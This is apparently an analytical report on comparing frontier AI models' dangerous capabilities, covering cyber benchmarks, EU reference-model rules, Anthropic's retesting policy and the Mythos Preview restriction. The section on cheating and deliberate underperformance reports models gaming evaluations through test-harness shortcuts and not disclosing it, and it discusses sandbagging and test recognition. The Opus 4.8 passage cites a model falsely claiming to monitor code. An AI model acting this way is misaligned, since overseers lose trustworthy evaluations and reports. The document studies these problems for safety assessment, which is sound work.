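Showing that two models are about equal takes many runs, because a small test can miss a real difference. Suppose the new model, M, and the baseline model, R, each succeed in 3 of 10 runs. The observed difference is zero, but by the normal approximation, M's true success rate could still be up to 34 percentage points higher than R's at the one-sided 95 percent confidence level. If R's safety depended on its failing most of the time, that evidence is not enough to clear M.

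A tester who wants to show that M is at most m better than R can estimate the number of runs each model needs:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

Here p is the success rate that both models are assumed to have, z₁ sets the risk of clearing M wrongly, and z₂ sets the chance of clearing it when the models are equal. For example, a test might use p = 0.3 and a margin of 10 percentage points, with a 5 percent risk of clearing M if it is 10 points better (z₁ = 1.645) and an 80 percent chance of clearing it if it is equal (z₂ = 0.842). This test needs 6.18 × 0.42 / 0.01, or about 260, runs of each model. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples the number of runs to about 1,040.

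A frontier developer could easily afford the 520 runs, which would cost about $44,000 at the $85 per run that AISI estimated for Opus 4.6. More expensive models and tight deadlines would make the testing harder. Testers can save some effort with tools such as AISI's optstop, which AISI says keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise enough.

But 260 runs on one network mostly measure how well a model attacks that network. Some training data might help R there but not M, even though M is better almost everywhere else. AISI has few simulated networks, so it treats comparisons from them as weaker evidence than comparisons from its short tasks. Adding different tasks supports a general claim more than repeating one task hundreds of times.

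Partial scores help too. If testers record only complete attacks, a model that reaches step 31 and one that stops at step 4 both count as failures. The average number of steps completed distinguishes them, although the steps are not equally hard. AISI also cautions that a model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for that step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

### Booz Allen's ranking

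The consulting firm Booz Allen compared more models, under conditions closer to a real network. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (September 2026) introduced the Cyber Weapon Index, which ranks 18 American and Chinese models. Each model controlled an attacking machine and issued commands one at a time, with no menu of tools and no supporting software.

The index is the average of two scores. For the first, a model searched two compiled programs for vulnerabilities without seeing the source code. One was a small program with a flaw the testers had planted, and the other was large production software with a real, previously unseen flaw. The second score depended on how far the model got in an intrusion into a defended network, with and without a stolen employee credential. Booz Allen checked progress against network traffic and security logs, so a model got no credit for wrongly claiming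 success.

Claude Mythos scored 74 for finding flaws and 86 for the intrusion, an average of 80. Grok-4.5 came second with 49, and GPT-5.6 Sol third with 46. Mythos was the only model to take over the network reliably without a credential. The table lists it only as "Claude Mythos", but a passage on vulnerability research refers to Mythos 5, so the score should not be attributed to Mythos Preview.

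Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13, which put it 15th. Yet Booz Allen reported that Claude Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos once the firm had given it an attack harness. Booz Allen published no index score for Sonnet with the harness, so The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* slightly overstates the result when it describes a 67-point gap "closed by plumbing". Mythos might also have moved ahead again with the same harness, but Booz Allen published no result for that. The finding still weakens any release rule based on the model without a harness. If R is restricted because it can take over a network alone, a much weaker M with the right harness may give an attacker nearly the same capability.

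The vulnerability results are also puzzling. Booz Allen wrote that all nine frontier models it tested through the developers' interfaces scored zero on the genuine flaw, but then wrote that Anthropic's frontier models had identified it and that only Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. As The Next Web noticed, the report does not reconcile the two statements. This matters because the firm treats performance on that flaw as the main thing separating Mythos from the other models.

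Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the results. Booz Allen (2026) announced the report together with Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against autonomous attacks, and the firm's finding that such attacks are imminent helps sell the product. That is a reason for other testers to repeat the work, particularly the harness result, though it doesn't show that the scores are wrong.

The report predicted that most models would be able to carry out the full attack within six months, by early March 2027. An updated edition includes an addendum that Booz Allen says supersedes the original rankings where noted. By October 28, the online index from Booz Allen (2026) covered 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 in first place. Three of the 30 had reached what the firm calls autonomous frontier capability, which was still far from "most". The best intrusion score for a Chinese model had risen from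 47 to 70, against an American high of 86, so the leaders were drawing closer together.

The test conditions in the October edition were also less equal. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused the attack requests because Booz Allen didn't have the special accounts that permit such requests. Their results therefore reflect their developers' access rules as well as the models' abilities, so they can't show whether either model matches Mythos.

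### Putting models on one scale

Different organizations run different tests, so M and R may have few scores in common. A combined index tries to get around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In a standard version, the chance that a model succeeds at a task is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

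θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the known scores. Two models that took different tests can be placed on the same scale if other models took both tests.

Suppose a is 1, R has ability 0 and M has ability 2. On a task of difficulty 0, R succeeds 50 percent of the time and M 88 percent. On an easy task of difficulty −3, the rates are 95 and 99 percent, so the same difference in ability changes the success rate by only 4 percentage points. The method can account for this by giving the easy task less weight when estimating the gap in ability, whereas a plain average of scores would make the models look closer than they are.

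CAISI uses an approach inspired by this theory. On its scale, a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If R solves a task 10 percent of the time, its odds are 1 to 9. A model 400 points ahead of R has odds of 10 to 9, so it solves the task about 53 percent of the time.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark scores in a similar way in its Epoch Capabilities Index. In June 2026 it adapted the method to about 15 hacking benchmarks. The version of Mythos Preview released to Anthropic's partners scored seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 scored three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, although the two intervals overlap.

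A single index score depends heavily on which benchmarks go into it. Most of Epoch AI's benchmarks tested the ability to exploit known flaws, and Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering new ones much less clear. XBOW, by contrast, found Mythos Preview excellent at finding flaws but weaker at exploiting them. The index alone doesn't show this disagreement, which matters to a defender deciding whether to worry more about new flaws or about attacks on known ones.

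The scoring rules behind the number also vary. Some benchmarks count a success only on the first attempt, while others allow 8, 12 or 16 attempts. This matters little if every model on a benchmark had the same number of attempts, since extra attempts make that benchmark easier for all of them. Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest possible score on some tests. For a test with 898 software flaws, it set the ceiling at 65 percent because the test's creators thought many of the flaws could not lead to a full exploit. It reports that any ceiling of at least 50 percent would have given similar results.

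Comparisons are also less reliable when one model has been tested less than the others. CAISI estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, all involving the same component of the Chrome browser. Other models had results from more tasks and more kinds of hacking, so CAISI gave Kimi K3 a wider confidence interval. A list of scores without intervals would make all the estimates look equally reliable.

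Even with complete data, two models can have the same combined score but different abilities. Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 both scored 38 on Booz Allen's index. Kimi K3 scored 38 on both halves of the index, while Muse Spark scored 20 for finding flaws and 56 for the intrusion. Muse Spark reached full control of the network and Kimi K3 did not. The two models are therefore not equivalent if the danger is that someone with a stolen password takes over a network. For a release decision, testers should compare scores for the skill that leads to the harm and use the combined index as background.

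### When a test becomes too easy

A test stops distinguishing between models once most of them score near the maximum. In AISI's suite of short hacking tasks, six would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and completed the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. These tasks can show that both models are very capable, but not which is better or by how much.

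Tests that are too easy are especially a problem when the reference model, R, is a safe one. If R and the model being judged, M, both score 100 percent, M automatically meets the condition of scoring no higher than R, even if M is far more capable. A rule for clearing models should therefore require tests that R often fails.

David Slater, co-founder of the security testing company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). He wants new tests to measure longer attacks and how much effort or money they take. The US government has been developing its own classified benchmark.

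Harder tests can reveal differences that easier ones miss. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used 226 challenges based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, or 38 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15 percent. A gap of 23 percentage points over that many challenges is very unlikely to be luck, and even Astra left most of them unsolved. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, so a regulator might want an independent repeat, but a test this large and difficult is much better for comparing models than a handful of tasks that both always complete.

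### Cheating and deliberate underperformance

The scores may also be misleading because a model can seem to break into a system when it has actually found a shortcut in the testing software. AISI calls this cheating and found that every model it tested had attempted it. The models often did not mention it when asked.

Cheating rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If testers count successful cheating as skill, the model that cheats more gets an unfair advantage. They have to check the records of the runs, either by reading them or with software, and decide how to score a run in which the model cheated. Counting it as a failure could also be wrong, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there.

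Underperforming on purpose, often called sandbagging, distorts a comparison most when only one of the two models does it. If the baseline model R does not sandbag and completes 14 percent of a set of tasks, while M could complete 16 percent but deliberately completes only 10, M would look clearly weaker than R and could pass a rule that it should fail. More runs would only make the tester more confident in the wrong answer. If M refused tasks openly, the tester would at least be alerted to the problem.

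Testers can give M the same task under several descriptions and see whether its score changes. They can also train the model on similar tasks, which may bring out an ability it had not been using. AISI has evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Models also sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which OpenAI lists among the limitations of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra. If M recognizes tests more often than R does, the two may be tested under different conditions even when they get the same instructions.

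## Clearing a new model because it is no more capable than an accepted one

A full assessment of a frontier model takes weeks of work by people with scarce skills. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of the evaluations it calls for. Many new models are smaller or slightly revised versions of models that have already been through this process, and repeating the full assessment may reveal little. A developer can avoid much of the work by showing that a new model, M, is no more capable than a safe reference model, R, whose risk it has already found acceptable.

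### The European Union's safe reference models

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the AI Act. It covers "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks from these models' capabilities. Every signatory has to assess four of them: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. A developer applies the reference-model rules to each risk separately, so R may be a safe reference model for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

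R normally qualifies only after its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The developer of M must also know enough about R, including its architecture, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. Even then, R does not qualify if there are other reasonable grounds to think its risk is unacceptable.

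In practice, developers can mostly use only their own models as R, because they must know R well. OpenAI, for example, could hardly clear a model by comparing it with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The Code presumes that a developer knows R well enough if it built R or has everything it would need to assess R fully, including the weights.

M counts as "similarly safe or safer" if the comparison with R meets three conditions:

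- The developer does not foresee any materially different way for M to cause the harm in question.
- M scores no higher than R on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference between the models, including in their propensities and safeguards, could be expected to increase the risk materially.

Developers may disregard a small increase in capability if it does not materially increase the risk. They must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and anything they do not know about R.

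*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together to release all three. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, it can rely on that work for Sonnet too, as long as it applies similar safeguards. This is the easiest case to defend because the same company trained both models together and Sonnet is the weaker of the two.

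The status removes some duties but leaves others in place:

| Duty | If M is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|
| The developer's own evaluations and risk analysis | Still applies |
| Report to the AI Office | Still applies, and must justify the comparison |
| Evaluation by independent outside testers | Waived |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Waived |
| Updated report every six months, for a developer's most capable models | Waived if M has the status for every risk |
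| Public summary of the report | Waived |

The shortcut mainly lets the developer skip outside scrutiny. That makes sense for a small model from the same family as a well-tested one, but outside testers are the most likely to notice a mistake in the comparison. The AI Office normally receives the developer's reasoning by the time M goes on the market, but the Code does not require the Office to approve it before release. The developer does not have to publish a summary for M, so the public may never learn that it used the shortcut.

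If R loses its status as a safe reference model, for example because new evidence shows that it is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer of M has six months to find another one or complete all the work it skipped. M can stay on the market in the meantime unless its developer finds M's risk unacceptable.

A model that was on the market before the chapter came out on July 10, 2025 can serve as R without a completed assessment if the developer has no reasonable grounds to doubt the model's safety. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. The exemption matters less as new flagship models become more capable, but it could still help a developer clear a small model.

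A separate exemption covers the Code's security rules, which guard against theft. A developer doesn't have to follow them for a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. The Code doesn't explain why, but a thief would gain little by stealing a model when a better one is free to download.

Signing the Code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that have signed all of it, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The AI Act is binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. According to The Next Web, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

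The Commission's page still shows the Code as published in July 2025, so the conditions for reference models have not changed. The chairs had suggested a review about every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a developer has complied with the Act, so the Commission could reject a developer's choice of reference model. Since August, it has also been able to penalize the developer if that choice led to a breach.

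### Anthropic's retesting triggers

Anthropic has used earlier models to decide when to test again since the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its changelog shows that it originally planned a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months of improvements made after training. Its method also included a sixfold buffer. A buffer wider than the interval between tests is useful because a model approaching a dangerous capability should set off a warning before the next tests are due.

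In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six, after finding that the shorter one led its teams to run frequent evaluations at the expense of more thorough testing and better methods. It also dropped the sixfold figure because it judged the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. The fourfold trigger, measured from the last model the company had fully assessed, remained until February 2026.

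Version 3.0 then removed the numbers and changed what the trigger led to. If Anthropic publicly deployed a model that it judged "significantly more capable" than those in its latest Risk Report, it had to publish a discussion of how the new model affected the report's analysis, but it did not have to repeat every test. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI developers' safety documents, describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle.

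Anthropic revised the rules for these discussions again in version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, 2026. Since then the comparison has been with every model whose risks the company has publicly analyzed, including in a system card. This can raise the baseline much sooner, because the company publishes a system card with every major release.

The difference already mattered for Claude Opus 4.8, whose system card came out two days later. Under the old wording, Opus 4.8 might well have counted as significantly more capable than the models in Anthropic's first Risk Report, which dated from February, before the company announced Mythos Preview. The new wording allowed Anthropic to compare it with Mythos Preview, which was stronger. The company published an analysis of Opus 4.8 anyway.

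A similar rule applies to models that Anthropic uses only internally. If Anthropic determines that such a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report does not assess every model separately and in full. The policy allows the company to analyze similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. Since July, a report also needs to cover only the models deployed by a set date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic explained that it holds Risk Reports to a higher standard than system cards, and that this standard is easier to meet without having to add last-minute developments. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, gives the cutoff as July 15, before the release of Claude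 Opus 5.

Models released after the cutoff get a system card, which can draw on the report. For example, Anthropic repeated the August report's misalignment risk rating in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and referred readers to that report for the reasons.

The report covered Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. Staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding and data generation. Axios reported no jump in performance like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, but a modest gain in capability can still matter in a model that does so much of the company's own work.

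### The tests Anthropic skipped for Claude Opus 4.8

Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's most capable model on general release in May 2026, but it was weaker overall than Mythos Preview, which only selected institutions could use because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 explains which tests the company left out because it had already run them on Mythos Preview.

Anthropic cut tests for biological weapons the most. It ran five automated evaluations but no uplift trials and no expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. For chemical weapons, it relied on what specialists had found with Mythos Preview. That model saved time by pulling together information from the scientific literature, but it sometimes made errors that would have made an attempt fail.

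Anthropic also did not repeat its staff survey on automated research for Opus 4.8. The company had already concluded that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Opus 4.8 fell between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on the company's capability index, so Anthropic wrote that both conclusions "carry over directly". As further evidence, it gave examples of mistakes staff had noticed in a sample of about 5,600 working sessions with Opus 4.8. In one, the model repeatedly claimed to be monitoring code changes when it was not.

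After running its full set of tests on Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that the model could not replace the world-leading specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon. If Opus 4.8 is weaker at the relevant skills, it can't replace them either.

Most of the automated results supported the premise that Opus 4.8 is no more capable than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scored 47 percent on a test of practical virology, compared with 57 percent for Mythos Preview. On nine general life-science tests, Opus 4.8 did worse on seven, tied on one and did better on one.

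Opus 4.8 also scored higher than Mythos Preview on two of the tests related to biological weapons. In one, models had to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic attributed most of this difference to its grading software, which it believed had wrongly penalized a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. Anthropic also said it does not use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

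In the other test, models had to predict how well different RNA sequences would perform an unspecified function. The score measures how closely a model's ranking matches the true one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 and Mythos Preview 0.768. Anthropic then looked only at the top 5 percent of sequences, since those are the ones a laboratory would make. On those sequences, Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214.

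*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the shortcut works only if Opus 4.8 is no more capable than Mythos Preview on every relevant measure, and cites these two results as counterexamples. Anthropic's explanation of the RNA result is reasonable, but the company added the narrower measure to its analysis for this card. The argument would have been stronger if Anthropic had chosen that measure before the test.

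The DNA result is harder to dismiss. If the grading was wrong, Mythos Preview's score of zero is weak evidence of which model is better at the task, so the comparison on this skill is best treated as missing. Anthropic could have made the comparison by correcting the software and regrading Mythos Preview.

Both models got full marks on one part of an automated virology task, so that part could not show which was more capable. Anthropic also used automated tests to decide that it did not need human ones, so if Opus 4.8 had a dangerous strength that only an expert would notice, this procedure would probably have missed it.

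Anthropic still tested Opus 4.8's hacking ability directly and assessed at length how the model tends to behave. It found that Opus 4.8 was somewhat easier than Opus 4.7 to hijack with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Anthropic's safeguards closed that gap in practice. Nobody could have predicted the problem from the models' capability ranking, which placed Opus 4.8 above Opus 4.7 and below Mythos Preview.

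The comparison did not lead to weaker safeguards either. Anthropic thought Opus 4.8 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, so it kept the classifiers and access controls it uses for other models with that ability. Because Opus 4.8 was going on general release, Anthropic also considered two additional ways a misaligned model could do harm, by sabotaging research at other AI companies or by interfering with decisions in major governments.

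In his review of the card, Mowshowitz raised the broader objection that a company could decide one model is too dangerous to release, then decide that the next needs no extra precautions because it is no more dangerous than the first. He did not think this had happened with Opus 4.8, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview over hacking and considered it acceptable in other respects. He accepted the decision to skip some of the manual tests, though he would have preferred Anthropic to run them to stay in practice.

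His reading fits the card. Anthropic used Mythos Preview as a baseline for biology, chemistry and automated research, where it had found that model's risk acceptable, but not for hacking, where it had not. Even in biology, though, Opus 4.8 could pose more risk because far more people could use it, and a small amount of help matters more when millions of people can get it.

Mowshowitz also noted that Opus 4.8 was better than Mythos at running an influence campaign when Anthropic tested versions without safeguards. Manipulation is one of the four risks in the EU's Code, so a developer with this result could not claim that its new model was no more capable in that area. The result did not affect Anthropic's own comparison because its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for manipulation.

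A restricted model could create a similar problem under the EU's rules. Suppose a developer accepts the risk of a powerful hacking model because only 50 vetted companies will use it. That model could then qualify as a safe reference model for hacking. A second model with the same scores would meet the benchmark condition even if it were offered to everyone, so a developer that looked only at the scores could wrongly clear it. The second model should still fail overall, because under the Code the developer must also consider any other reason to think the risk is higher, and the Code lists a model's distribution and number of users among the sources of risk.

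### How small increases add up

Suppose a fully tested model, R, scores 30 points on a test of dangerous capability. A developer lets each new model skip the full assessment if it scores no more than 2 points higher than the one before. The first release may score 32, the second 34, and the tenth 50. In general, if m is the permitted increase, the nth release can score as high as:

S(R) + n × m

With m = 2 and n = 10, that is 20 points above R. If the danger begins at a score of 45, the eighth release crosses that point with 46, and the developer will not have fully assessed any model since R.

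Measurement error makes this worse if testers are under pressure to clear models. Random errors partly cancel out over ten comparisons, but permitted increases in capability add up, and so do the errors from habitually explaining away high scores.

Comparing every release with R itself solves this problem, because the limit stays at S(R) + m however many releases there have been. In the example, the first release, at 32 points, can still skip the full assessment, but the second, at 34, cannot. If R stays the reference model permanently, nine of the ten releases need one.

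A developer can reduce this burden without reintroducing the drift if a model becomes the new reference only after it passes a full assessment. The second release would be assessed at 34 points and, if accepted, would become the new R. The third, at 36, could then skip the full assessment, and the fourth, at 38, would need one. The developer would fully assess five of the ten releases, at 34, 38, 42, 46 and 50 points, and no model would be more than 2 points above one that had been fully assessed. The developer could also discover during the assessment at 46 that the model had become dangerous.

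The EU's Code seems to follow this approach, though it could be clearer. R must have completed the full assessment unless it was on the market before July 2025. The Code calls the work that M's developer skips "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment, so on the most natural reading, M has not completed it and can't serve as the reference for the next model. But the Code doesn't explicitly forbid using M this way, and a developer could argue that M completed everything the rules required of it. The AI Office could settle the matter with one line of guidance.

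Anthropic's current trigger gives less protection. A model that is slightly stronger than the previous one does not require an analysis, but if the company voluntarily publishes an analysis of it, that model becomes part of the baseline. The next model has to be significantly stronger than that before an analysis is required. Regular Risk Reports limit the drift, since each has to cover every publicly deployed model up to its cutoff date. A company that releases a model every six weeks would release two to four in the three to six months between reports. At 2 points each, that is 4 to 8 points of drift instead of 20.

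Anthropic's models show signs of moving gradually toward one of its thresholds. In April 2026, the company judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Two months later, in the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about that model but called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It believed that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anyone who checked only whether each model had crossed the threshold would have seen no change.

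### Medical devices cleared by comparison

US regulators have used a similar shortcut for medical devices since 1976. Under the 510(k) process, a manufacturer can sell many kinds of device without proving directly that they are safe and effective. It must instead show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called a predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer also needs evidence that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question.

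Devices sold before the 1976 law can serve as predicates, much as AI models released before July 2025 can serve as reference models under the EU's Code. A device cleared through 510(k) can also become the predicate for the next one, so a chain of comparisons can run for decades without any device in it being fully reviewed.

DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant with a metal ball that moved against a metal socket, illustrates the danger. It reached the US market through 510(k) without a clinical trial, and the manufacturer recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed repeat surgery. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its predicates in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2013) and found a family tree of 95 devices going back more than five decades. The change from one device to the next could look small, even though the final combination of parts was new.

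The FDA had by then asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, to review the process. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the institute concluded that 510(k) could not establish that a device was safe and effective, because it only compared the device with others, many of which nobody had systematically assessed. It recommended that the FDA replace the process rather than try to improve it, and that the new process use better evidence from both before and after a device goes on sale. The institute did not conclude that devices cleared through 510(k) were generally unsafe.

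The FDA replied that it was open to proposals for improving 510(k) but should not eliminate it, and the process is still in use. In 2018 the agency reported that nearly 20 percent of the devices it was clearing relied on predicates more than ten years old, and it proposed encouraging manufacturers to use newer ones. A newer predicate is more likely to reflect current safety standards, but using one does little to limit drift if it was itself cleared by comparison.

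The institute's main criticism also applies to AI, since equivalence to R is only as reassuring as the evidence about R. But the comparison is imperfect because a medical device has a stated purpose, which regulators can check against another device's, while the purpose of a general-purpose model depends on its users. Some of them will look for the one harmful task at which M is better than R.

A new device also has to work about as well as its predicate, because a pacemaker that does less may kill the patient. The AI test is simpler in one respect, since the developer only has to rule out that M is better than the accepted model at dangerous skills. But the developer has to rule this out for every relevant skill, and a single faulty measurement can leave the result in doubt, as the DNA test for Opus 4.8 showed.

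The FDA reviews a manufacturer's evidence and decides whether to clear the device, while under the EU's Code the developer makes the comparison and reports it. Regulators also have more chance to learn from experience with devices. Doctors noticed that ASR patients were returning for surgery, and national registries of joint replacements recorded the failures. There might be no smaller failures before someone makes a biological weapon with a model's help, so a record without incidents is weak evidence that either M or R is safe.

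## How developers restricted models at the level of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release on April 7, 2026, because it judged from the model's capabilities that general release would be too dangerous. The model had not crossed any threshold that the company had written down beforehand, and Anthropic stated in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction.

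### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to organizations that maintain widely used software instead of releasing it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organizations. By June, about 150 organizations had received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

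Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it wanted the maintainers of important software to fix flaws before other developers had similar models. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The same ability could help defenders repair software or help attackers break into it. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and thought some of them might be less careful.

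Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic used classifiers to detect misuse but not to block anything, because partners needed to do work that looks like an attack, such as writing exploits. The main safeguard was therefore the choice of partners. The restriction addressed only the risk of hacking. Anthropic judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

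Anthropic's Logan Graham said the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), so calling this a canceled launch is slightly misleading. Staff had used an early version since February 24, and a small outside group had also tried the model. Graham described the feedback as "overwhelmingly clear".

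### What Mythos Preview could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for software flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed what might be wrong, and ran the program to check. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they started each copy of the model on a different file, beginning with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

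In one search, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When computers exchange data over the internet, they number each byte so that the receiver can report which ones have arrived. OpenBSD didn't check where a reported range began. It also compared positions by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign, which gives the wrong answer when they are about 2³¹ apart. An attacker could choose a starting point that OpenBSD's comparisons would place both before a gap in the data and after the last byte received, a combination that should be impossible and that crashed the machine. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen other problems.

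Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that the ability to build exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model. What worried the company most was that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into working pieces of an attack and then combine the pieces. The gap between it and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, was very large:

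| Test | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine | 181 | 2, in several hundred attempts |
| ExploitBench: flaws, out of 41 in the engine used by Chrome, that the model used to run any code it liked | 21 | 0 |
| ExploitGym: flaws exploited as intended, out of 898 | 157 | 15 |
| Programs fully hijacked, from about 7,000 starting points in open-source code | 10 | 0 |

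The Firefox figure is less impressive than it looks because Anthropic gave the model crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found and left out some of the browser's usual defenses. Almost all 181 exploits also relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws from the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it used four flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

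ExploitBench is stronger evidence. Academic researchers built it, kept standard defenses on, and checked the results and transcripts that Anthropic sent them. The only other model to reach the top level did so on two of the 41 flaws, using a custom harness.

In April, outsiders could check little of Anthropic's evidence about new flaws, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of them and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of some of its findings, which will let anyone confirm later that the company had those findings at the time. It also hired security experts to review 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings exactly matched the model's in 89 percent of cases.

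In tests by outside partners, an early version of the model failed to find any new way out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that was up to date and properly set up.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was well ahead at building exploits, but was much less sure that the model was a large advance in finding flaws.

Epoch AI counted newly recorded high-severity and critical flaws at 21 organizations and found that the number was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. The increase could mean that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws than older models, but those organizations were also searching much harder, with Anthropic paying for a lot of the work. If a company runs 3.6 times as many searches with the same tool and finds 3.6 times as many flaws, its count rises by 260 percent. To separate the two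 effects, someone would have to test Mythos Preview and an older model on the same code with the same budget.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its maintainers had already checked for flaws with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding flaws. The result may also mean that curl had few flaws left to find. In general, though, Mythos Preview appears to have raised fewer false alarms than its predecessors, which saves defenders a lot of time. This is partly because it can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

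The best-known challenge to Anthropic's account came from AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix security flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an attacker take complete control of a machine over a network. The smallest model uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

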